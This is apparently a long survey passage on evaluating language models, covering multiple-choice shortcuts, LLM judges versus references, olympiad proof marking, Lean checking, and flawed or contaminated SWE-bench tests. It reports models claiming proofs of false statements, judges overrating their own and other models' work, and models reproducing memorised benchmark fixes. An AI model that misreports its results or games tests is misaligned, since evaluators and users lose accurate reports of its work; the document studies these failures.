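Multiple choice avoids these problems because the program only has to compare a letter with the key, but the options also help the model. Suppose the counting problem offered 12, 130, 142 and 987. About a seventh of the numbers are multiples of 7, and dropping one in eleven of those leaves roughly 130, so an estimate is enough to choose the right option. Without the options, the model might answer 129 or 131.

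A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options instead of four, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong ones, which may have made them easier to recognise.

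These figures show that the clues exist, not that models normally use them. Without the special training, the same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined what reasoning models write under the same condition. Some relied on superficial cues, but others recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or worked out the hidden question. An exam might reasonably reward some of those skills.

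Models usually score lower when multiple-choice questions are asked without their options. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models lost an average of 31.3 percentage points on 2,576 medical exam questions when the options were removed, and the two models specialised in medicine lost the most. Guessing cannot explain all of this drop. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores k + (1 − k)/4, so guessing adds at most 25 points, and adds that much only if the model knows none of the answers. Options also let a model rule out wrong answers or recognise an answer it could not recall. The rest of the drop must come from losing that help, from questions that are vague without their options, or from stricter marking.

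To remove vague questions, Chandak and colleagues kept only those that two people considered specific enough to have one right answer, which cut the set by more than half. Models answered without seeing the multiple-choice options, and an LLM compared each reply with the reference answer, a method the team calls answer matching. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, recent LLM graders agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

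A test on hard MATH problems measured how well each grading method agreed with Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, using Scott's pi, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa. Answer matching with a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, which is nearly 400 times as large, scored 0.72 when it judged without a reference, and multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice gave the wrong result, the model being tested had picked the right option but could not produce the answer itself. Math-Verify also makes mistakes, so the 0.97 shows agreement with an imperfect standard.

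Evidence is mixed on whether removing the answer options changes how models rank. In the same study, GPQA Diamond scores fell by more than 20% without options, and several models changed rank. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs moved down. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 news questions, with and without options, and found that options raised the scores but left the chatbots' relative results much the same.

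Answer options can also lower scores. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) used puzzles about what one character thinks another believes. Reasoning models did substantially better without the options, apparently because they had been trying to justify each option instead of working through the story. But Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed.

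Multiple choice also hides faulty answer keys. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) had models either choose an option or write a program to compute the answer. An audit flagged 19 of the 67 problem templates as defective. Removing them raised scores by 6 to 18 points when models wrote programs, but by only 2 to 6 points when they chose an option. When the key is wrong, a model that calculates correctly is marked wrong, but it can still pick the keyed answer if it is choosing among options.

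### When the judge disagrees with the reference

In January 2026, *Judging Against the Reference* tested whether judges follow the reference even when it is false. The team took short-answer questions from four datasets and replaced each reference with another answer. For example, one question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the team changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A judge following its instructions should accept the reply "Bing Russell" because it matches the new reference, but the judge noted that the reference was incorrect and rejected the reply.

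The table shows the share of such matching replies that judges accepted. The random replacements were answers to other questions, and GPT-5 wrote the plausible ones. NQ-Open contains general-knowledge questions, and SciQ contains science exam questions.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 32.1% | 76.2% |
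| Qwen3 30B | 50.6% | 14.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges and finds that larger models are no better. But in its own results, the two strongest reasoning models had almost overcome it, and their remaining errors were mostly of the opposite kind. On SciQ with random replacements, GPT-5 accepted 8% of the replies that were true but contradicted the reference, while the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B accepted 76%.

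Changing the prompt helped less. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on SciQ was 49 points lower with random replacements than with the original references. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

The practical risk is smaller than these numbers suggest, because the replacement references were false. A judge that rejected "Bing Russell" was right about the book. Overriding the reference does harm when the reference is right and the judge is mistaken, and the evidence on that case is more reassuring. Expert references greatly improved judges' grading of finance questions they couldn't answer themselves. Judges also overrode the reference least often on facts that change quickly, where their own knowledge is most likely to be out of date.

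### One acceptable answer or many

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho kept the judge and its instructions the same and varied what the judge was shown. Their study, published in October 2026, includes one dataset of questions with a single right answer and one of news summaries. For the questions, the judge had to tell right answers from wrong ones. The source was a passage of background knowledge, and the reference was the correct answer. For the summaries, the judge had to find sentences with factual errors. The source was the news article, and the reference was a summary written by a person.

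The scores are balanced accuracy, the same measure as in the team's test with source documents, so guessing again scores 0.5.

| What the judge saw besides the text it was judging | Single-answer questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source and reference | 0.903 | 0.618 |

For single-answer questions, the reference answer helped graders more than the source did. This is partly because a right answer usually repeats the reference, which makes it easy to pass. The advantage was small on wrong answers alone, where graders caught 88% with the reference and 85% with the source.

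For news summaries, giving the judge the reference summary as well as the article removed about three-quarters of the improvement that the article alone had brought. The judge found more of the errors, but it also wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. This is probably because a summary leaves out most of the article. Suppose an article reports a factory fire, its cause and the number of people injured. If the reference summary mentions only the injuries, the judge flags a sentence about the cause because the reference doesn't support it, even though the article does.

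Three runs of each experiment gave nearly the same results. The team had predicted the news result in writing beforehand, whereas the question-answering test was exploratory. Both experiments used a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Revising on the judge's feedback

Errors in a judge's verdicts do more damage when a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own answers after reading a judge's report, and scored the revisions with a program. An uninformed judge wasn't given information that the answer had to conform to. On the instruction-following test, it didn't see the instructions. On question answering, it saw the question but not the background knowledge, and on arithmetic, it saw the solution but not the problem.

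| After one revision | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from an uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| The scoring program's own verdict | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction-following test, using a judge that saw none of the instructions was worse than using no judge. Its reports led the models to fix 90 requirements they had missed and break 331 they had met, while models told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. Over three rounds with this judge on a smaller sample, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68%. In a less extreme test, where the judge saw the user's request without its detailed requirements, the share still fell by 8 points.

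The harm was smaller on arithmetic, where it was within the margin of error, and on question answering, where it was about the same as the harm from telling the model to revise. Feedback from an informed judge did not reliably help either. Gemini's feedback slightly lowered the arithmetic score, while Claude Haiku 4.5's feedback improved all three scores.

The program's verdict gave the best results in every column of the table. On arithmetic, the program only compared the answer with the key, so its feedback showed that an answer was wrong but not why. It never triggered a revision of a right answer, so it never turned one into a wrong answer. A deployed system has no answer key for new questions, which makes this more an upper bound than a practical method.

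### When a reference carries over

These results suggest that a reference helps a judge when any answer that differs from it in meaning is wrong. When the reference is one of many acceptable answers, the judge may treat a difference as an error even though it isn't evidence of one.

Some tasks with objectively correct answers still can't be graded reliably against a single reference, because they have more than one right answer. Suppose a problem asks for any number above 1,000 that is divisible by both 7 and 11. If the reference is 1,001, a judge that only compares answers will reject 1,078, which is also right, while a program that tests divisibility will accept both. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a network with a certain property. Checking the property can be easy even when it is hard to tell whether two networks have the same structure. Programs and proofs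 also have many correct forms, so evaluators run tests on the programs and use marking schemes for the proofs.

Conversely, an open-ended answer can contain details with only one correct value. A sample letter would be a poor reference for judging the letter to the brother, but a grader with a note that the silence lasted six years could catch the error in a draft that said ten years.

The rule has had little testing between these extremes. Chandak and colleagues excluded questions with several right answers. They suggest giving the judge a list of the right answers to such questions, but they didn't measure how complete the list must be. *Judging Against the Reference* covers only question answering. The news experiment tested judges on finding factual errors, so it doesn't show whether a reference helps a judge predict which summary readers would prefer. A stronger judge might also be better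 at using an article and a reference together, since GPT-5 followed false references far more faithfully than GPT-4o did.

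## Grading olympiad proofs

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive integer n. One student factors the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive integers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 6. A second student notes that the expression is 0 when n is 1, and shows that going from n to n + 1 always adds 3n(n + 1), a multiple of 6. A third student checks every n up to 100 and claims that this proves the statement.

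The first two proofs are correct and have almost no text in common. The third proves nothing, although every line of it is true. As with the counting problem, whether an answer is correct is an objective matter. But as with the letter to the brother, there are many good answers, so a program has no fixed answer to match a proof against.

### Marks out of seven

Olympiads usually mark each problem from 0 to 7. A complete proof earns 7, a proof with a tiny slip the contestant could easily have fixed earns 6, and one with a small gap away from the central argument earns 5. A lot of real progress earns 2, a little earns 1, and pages of special cases earn 0. This scale has no entry for 3 or 4 because graders first decide whether a solution contains all the main ideas, then deduct points from 7 if it does or add points from 0 if it doesn't.

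A marking scheme spells this out for one problem. A scheme for n³ − n might look like this:

| What the solution contains | Points |
|---|---|
| Factors the expression into three consecutive numbers | 2 |
| Shows that at least one of them is even | 1 |
| Shows that one of them is a multiple of 3 | 2 |
| Concludes that 6 divides the product, because 2 and 3 have no common factor | 2 |
| Alternative: a complete proof by any other method | 7 |
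| Only checks particular values of n | 0 |

Without the "alternative" row, a strict grader would give the second student almost nothing for a perfect proof.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) includes a grading scheme for a problem about polynomials from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to its simplest case and 2 points for each of the next three steps. It also sets caps. For example, a solution with a flawed final step can score at most 5.

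Experts don't always agree on how many points an incomplete proof deserves, which is partly a matter of convention. When Ma and colleagues had more than one expert mark the same solution, the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators' marks were within one point of each other in 85% of cases but identical in only 58%.

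### The 2025 USA olympiad

The four graders in Petrov and colleagues' study had each been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the previous year. The olympiad publishes no official solutions, so they collected solutions from an online forum, checked them and wrote their own marking schemes. The first models attempted the problems within hours of the olympiad releasing them, too soon for solutions to have entered the training data. Each model tried each problem four times, and two graders marked every attempt independently. The graders didn't know which model had written which solution, although the last five models were added late and were not fully anonymous.

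Most models scored close to zero. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models earned full marks. The four strongest got nearly all their points from the two easiest problems, 1 and 4, and contamination may have helped some of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%, but Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, as released before the contest.

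The graders also recorded the first error in each failed solution, which helps explain why the same generation of models did so well on contests graded only on the final answer. Arithmetic and algebra were mostly sound. The most common fault was flawed logic, such as an unjustified step, and o3-mini often called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it. Like the third student, many models also checked small cases and asserted that the pattern continued, which earns full marks on the AIME whenever the pattern is true.

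Training on final answers seems to have caused some errors. Problem 5 asks for every k that makes a certain expression an integer. QwQ, an open model from Alibaba, worked out that every even k works, then gave only 2 as its boxed answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training methods that reward a model for a single boxed result.

Scores on final answers are a better guide now, but they can still mislead. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists seven models with both kinds of score:

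| Model | Final-answer contests | 2026 USA olympiad (proofs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.86, so final-answer scores mostly predict how models rank on proofs. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 4 points apart on final answers and 48 points apart on proofs, a gap worth almost three of the olympiad's six problems. MathArena warns that its proof contests are too small for reliable comparisons between individual models, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

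Petrov and colleagues also tried replacing their human graders with three models, each given the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked script. The experts had awarded the eleven candidates an average of 4.6 points out of 42. The average was 9.4 with o4-mini as the grader, 17.5 with Claude 3.7 and 18.7 with o3-mini. The experts gave o3-mini's own solutions 0.9 points, while o3-mini gave them 19.5. It also ranked QwQ first, with 23.8 points against the experts' 1.2, and ranked the experts' top model ninth.

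The grades from o4-mini were closest to the experts', but it overrated solutions by OpenAI models, including its own, by an average of 8.5 points, compared with 2.8 for solutions by other companies' models. It overrated its own solutions less than those of o1-pro and o3-mini, so a simple preference for its own work doesn't explain the gap. It may have failed to detect errors of a kind that it also makes.

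### A jury of three models

For the 2026 contest, the MathArena team built a procedure around these weaknesses. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes it in detail:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions. The team then rewrote much of most schemes, because some drafts rejected small variations on valid approaches.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rewrote every candidate's proof in one formal style, to stop judges from rewarding presentation. The team checked by hand that it followed its instructions, which included leaving the mathematics alone.
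3. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each marked the rewritten proof and could run code to check calculations.
4. If the three marks were within one point of each other, the lowest became the score. Otherwise each judge read all three assessments and marked again, and the lowest of the new marks counted. (A bug actually set the limit at two points. The team recommends one.)
5. People reviewed every solution.

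The grading schemes mattered more than the team had expected. Small problems in their wording often misled the model judges and caused much of the disagreement with human marks.

Taking the lowest mark corrects for lenient judges, but it also fails more sound proofs. Suppose each of three judges passes a flawed proof 30% of the time and fails a sound one 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three then pass a flawed proof only 2.7% of the time, but at least one fails a sound proof 14% of the time. Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so both effects are weaker in practice. The rule makes sense only if judges are much more often too lenient than too harsh, as the MathArena team had found.

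The team published what each judge would have done alone. The table shows how many percentage points the jury and each judge added to the score that people settled on after their review:

| Author of the proofs | Score after human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | −0.6 | 0 | +6.0 | +11.3 |
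| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | −0.6 | 0 | +11.9 | +19.1 |

GPT-5.4 barely overrated any model's proofs, but Gemini and Claude were lenient judges, and both added more points the worse the proofs were. Gemini overrated its own proofs by 11 points and Claude's by 19, while Claude overrated its own by 12 and Gemini's by 6. Self-preference doesn't explain why Gemini overrated Claude's proofs more than its own. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because a proof that deserves the full 7 points can't be overrated. The 2025 results show the same pattern. As a grader, o3-mini added 6 points to the best candidate's score and 19 to its own, which was the lowest.

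As with short answers, a generous judge narrows the gap between models. If Gemini had been the only judge, GPT-5.4's lead over Claude would have been 29 points instead of 48.

For these three candidates, GPT-5.4 alone would have given nearly the same scores as the whole jury. The jury's advantage is that nobody needs to know beforehand which judge is reliable. The jury's scores closely matched human review, but the reviewers read the judges' explanations as they worked, which makes the match weaker evidence that the jury grades accurately. On the two geometry problems, where many solutions ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the judges had together found every relevant error.

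The reviewers also found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, while Qwen3.5-397B tended to leave out important details and GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that were hard to parse. Clarity is the open-ended part of a proof problem, and it has little effect on the mark out of seven unless a missing detail leaves a gap in the proof.

### Testing the graders

To measure graders more systematically, Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, which contains 145 problems from six competitions and 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Five experts marked the proofs using schemes drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and judged about 85% of those schemes to be reasonable. The experts were told to treat the schemes as guides and to credit valid alternatives.

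The team then had six models mark the same proofs with different kinds of help. The proofs were marked out of seven, and the table shows how many points higher than the experts each model marked on average. A negative number means the model was too harsh.

| Grader | No help | Reference proof | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
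| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

All six graders were too generous when they had neither a marking scheme nor a reference proof, and the scheme helped much more than the proof did. Adding the proof to the scheme made all six more generous than they were with the scheme alone, and it increased the average error for all but o3. This may be because a grader who has just read a complete proof can easily fill in the steps that the candidate left out. For short answers, the reference is nearly all that a judge needs, but a reference proof doesn't specify how many marks to deduct for a missing step.

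The best combination, which Ma and colleagues call ProofGrader, was o3 with both kinds of help, run several times with the results combined. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. A single run of o3 with the same help came within one point of the experts' marks 76.5% of the time, while two experts came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Researchers also tested whether ProofGrader is accurate enough to be useful by having it choose one of 16 proofs that a model wrote for each problem. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14 points, while always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. A simpler grader that only marked proofs right or wrong chose proofs that averaged 2.48.

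A pass or fail verdict is enough for many purposes and is easier to get right than partial marks. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 proofs with expert marks, and found that cheap judges were as accurate as the most capable ones when both had a reference solution. Earlier work without references had put the cheap judges about 10% behind. In *RefGrader* (2025), Mahdavi and colleagues found that models were good at flagging incorrect solutions but poorly calibrated when awarding partial credit.

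To test partial credit, Ospanov and colleagues took sound proofs of the six problems from the 2025 USA olympiad, chose a target mark for each, and planted errors that should lower the score to exactly that mark. Some errors were as small as imprecise notation or a lemma applied without justification. An error in a fundamental step also lost points in the later steps that depended on it. After two annotators marked the results, 48 solutions remained.

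They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. When given the reference and the marking scheme, every model they tested scored below 0.70, a common minimum for automated marking in education. Without either, the best score was 0.53.

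Individual models varied widely. With MathArena's prompt and a majority vote over 16 attempts, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.64 and was slightly too harsh. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.45 and was too generous by 1.4 points, while Kimi K2.5 scored 0.28 and was too generous by 2.2 points. Some small models did better without the reference and the scheme, because they couldn't follow the reference and made things up.

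The team's remedy, MABGrader, has the model write a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair each defence is, and devotes most of its attempts to the marks that look promising. The team reports an average improvement in kappa of 26.4% over ProofGrader's prompt, but the gains differed widely across the four models tested. Kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best grader of the four.

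These results are hard to reconcile with the nearly perfect marks from MathArena's jury, but the tasks differ. The planted errors sit inside otherwise correct text, whereas a model that fails at an olympiad problem often makes more obvious mistakes. MathArena also had people repair the marking schemes, and its strictest judge was a very strong one. The kappa values are also uncertain because they come from only 48 solutions to six problems. The best models can probably mark typical olympiad scripts well with a carefully written scheme, but may miss a subtle flaw in a proof that looks right. University mathematics may be no easier to mark. MathArena cites *QEDBench* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, as part of its evidence that LLM judges are biased.

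### Official marks and private ones

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the coordinators who mark the students' work also marked solutions from some AI companies. Luong and Lockhart report that the coordinators applied the same criteria to Gemini Deep Think as to the students. Their announcement adds that this review confirmed the answers but did not validate the system or the process behind them. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, likewise said that the review did not validate the models' methods or the amount of computing they used, as quoted in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. The article also notes that models often write many solutions and submit the one they rate best, which a student can't do. An official mark therefore establishes whether the submitted text is a proof, but doesn't make the model's performance comparable with a student's.

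OpenAI announced the same score that year, 35 points, based on marks from former medallists, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores*. These graders, however, were outside the contest's own process.

In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader calls claims that AI solutions were officially graded "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual coordinators is not the same as marking through channels that the whole organisation endorses. The grader writes that employees of one AI company brought laptops to a dinner after the closing ceremony and asked for their model's solutions to be marked on the spot. Another coordinator, in *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, complains that no formal rules governed AI participation, and points out that a student who scores zero on a problem still has that mark published. A company can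 keep quiet about a bad result, so the published AI scores are probably better than the full set.

The rules for testing AI models looked somewhat stricter in 2026. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and they had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu, one of the two firms with a perfect score, said that the rules banned human intervention and that the organisers did the grading. Deedy Das's four perfect scores came from his own unofficial test.

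Private marking probably matters least for perfect scores. A reader of the coordinator's post remarks that a clean proof along the expected lines is quick and easy to mark, and that messy proofs are harder. Messy proofs also give a grader with an interest in the result the most room to be lenient.

Two university contests let MathArena use their official juries in 2025. The organisers of the Miklós Schweitzer competition in Hungary didn't tell their graders that one set of solutions came from an AI. The Putnam graders in the United States knew that six sets came from AI systems, but not which model had written each one. They marked these sets in the second round, alongside the best human scripts. The top system, built on a DeepSeek model, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three contestants. Hiding the author is a precaution that takes little effort, but few of the laboratories'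 own gradings are known to have included it.

Grading is harder to organise for research problems because they come without a marking scheme and few people are qualified to read the answers. *First Proof* (2026), a test by Abouzaid and colleagues that uses questions from mathematicians' own research, has relied on paid expert referees. That works for a small set of problems but would be very expensive for hundreds.

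### Asking for proofs of false statements

One way to avoid marking proofs is to ask for a proof that can't exist. For BrokenArXiv, the MathArena team collects claims that recent papers have refuted, such as disproved conjectures, and asks models to try to prove them. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge doesn't have to follow the mathematics. It only has to establish what the model claims to have done:

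| The model's response | Points |
|---|---|
| Claims to have proved the false statement | 0 |
| Quietly changes the statement and proves that instead | 1 |
| Admits to changing it, or to having no complete proof | 2 |
| Points out that the statement is false | 3 |

This is much easier for an LLM judge. On 100 responses, the judge agreed with a human annotator 95 times, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

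In 2025, when models failed to solve an olympiad problem, they almost always claimed to have solved it. On the August 2026 edition of BrokenArXiv, GPT-6 Astra didn't claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91. A reader checking its proofs therefore wastes less time on false claims of success.

Other strong models admit failure less often. Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% on the October edition, below the 66.7% that a model would get by always giving up, although it got 83% of that month's final-answer questions right. A good score on answers evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will admit when it has no answer. The test measures only honesty about failure, so a model could score well on it and still write flawed proofs of true statements.

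### What a proof checker settles

The other way to avoid human marking is to have the model write its proof in a formal language. In Lean, the most widely used one, the author writes every definition and step in code, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. Fluent writing doesn't affect the result.

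Lean does not check whether the statement in the code is the one somebody meant to prove. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone could prove in Lean that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A missing condition or a slightly wrong definition can cause the same kind of mismatch in a research problem, where it is much harder to spot.

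MathArena's ArXivLean benchmark checks the formal statement and the proof separately. First, a team member who knows Lean well compares each formal statement with the claim in the source paper. Later, a program called Comparator checks that the model has proved the original formal statement without altering its meaning. The first check still takes an expert, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

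Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, but a low score doesn't mean that a model can't do the mathematics. The model may have a correct proof in words but fail to write it in Lean. GPT-6.1 Sol leads every part of MathArena except ArXivLean, where it scored 35.8% against 47.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. The MathArena team suspects that Opus scored higher because it is better at programming. The team also kept only problems whose proofs looked practical to write in Lean, and reports that models score close to zero without that selection.

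The same trade-off applies to new results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45% of them came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's November 2026 post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. A mathematician who wants to rely on one of those results has to read the formal statement and its definitions, but for the other 400 or so manuscripts, somebody has to read the whole argument. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Lean would reject a proof with a sign error in one of its steps, but if the error were in the statement, it would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

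## Software tests as the standard of correctness

A suite of software tests works much like a proof checker. A program runs the candidate model's code and reports which tests pass. But someone has to write the tests, and they may not match the task. Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the positive integers below any given limit that are divisible by 7 but not by 11. If the only test uses a limit of 1,000, a function that always returns 130 will pass, which is a false positive. If the test calls the function `count_sevens` but the task description doesn't include that name, a correct function with another name will fail, which is a false negative. SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, has tests with both faults.

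### How a SWE-bench task works

Each task comes from a real change to an open-source project. A user reported an issue, and a developer fixed it with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. The pull request also added or edited some tests. For the benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues restored the code to its state before the fix. The candidate model sees that code and the text of the issue, but not the tests. Once it submits a patch, a program runs two sets of tests:

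- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they check that the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The patch has to pass every test in both sets, but the developer wrote the fail-to-pass tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user complained that pylint's diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that indicate what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model corrects the diagrams but gives its function a different name, the test file crashes while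 loading, before it checks any diagrams.

OpenAI calls such tests narrow. It calls tests wide if they check for behavior the task description doesn't mention. For example, in a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the developer's pull request fixed three issues. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so a model that fixes only the described issue fails.

SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove these problems. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept the 500 that seemed fair. This version became the standard measure of coding ability.

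### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the slow progress was due to the models or to flawed tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

| Result of the review | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
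|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious flaw found | 40.6% | 56 |

That makes 82 flawed tasks, about 16% of the benchmark, which OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. The other 418 tasks make up 83.6%. A model that scored 80.9% without solving any of the flawed tasks would have solved about 97% of the rest, leaving only 13 or 14 fair tasks on which a better model could do better.

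Scores still kept rising, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June 2026 (Digital Applied, 2026). That is 475 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. Either it guessed details that those tasks left out, or it reproduced them from its training data.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to find coding tasks whose tests are too strict. Each judge read a task's description and tests and decided whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both judges said no. On tasks that people or earlier results had classified, the pair caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. The four wrongly flagged tasks did have tests that required a choice the description didn't state, such as an exact error message. Nearly all the leading systems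 passed them, presumably because they guessed the original developer's choice.

The judges flagged 23% of all the tasks in Verified. The 30 best systems on its public leaderboard solved, on average, 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To find out whether the failed patches were correct, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests for the flagged tasks, then reran 2,186 of the failed patches, and 61% passed. Counting those as solved would raise the 30 systems' scores by up to 12 points.

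But loosened tests can also let wrong patches through. When Claude had to loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had previously failed now passed, and most of those were probably wrong. The share of the 2,186 patches that were correct is therefore probably well below 61%, though still large.

Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* earlier put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%, and the page now carries the label "Flawed". Tests that reject valid fixes also affect the data that developers use to train coding models. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set built in the same way as the benchmark, and judged that 1,091 of them (48%) had such tests. It counted a task only if the tests had rejected a concrete alternative fix.

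### Answers in the training data

Contamination explains the rest. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so a model's training data may include the official fix, the tests or the release notes. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning for this task mentioned that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

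OpenAI then looked for signs that GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had seen the tasks during training. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and official fix, and had it question the three models for up to 15 turns. A separate model checked that GPT-5's questions didn't give too much away. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini gave the exact line numbers of a change.

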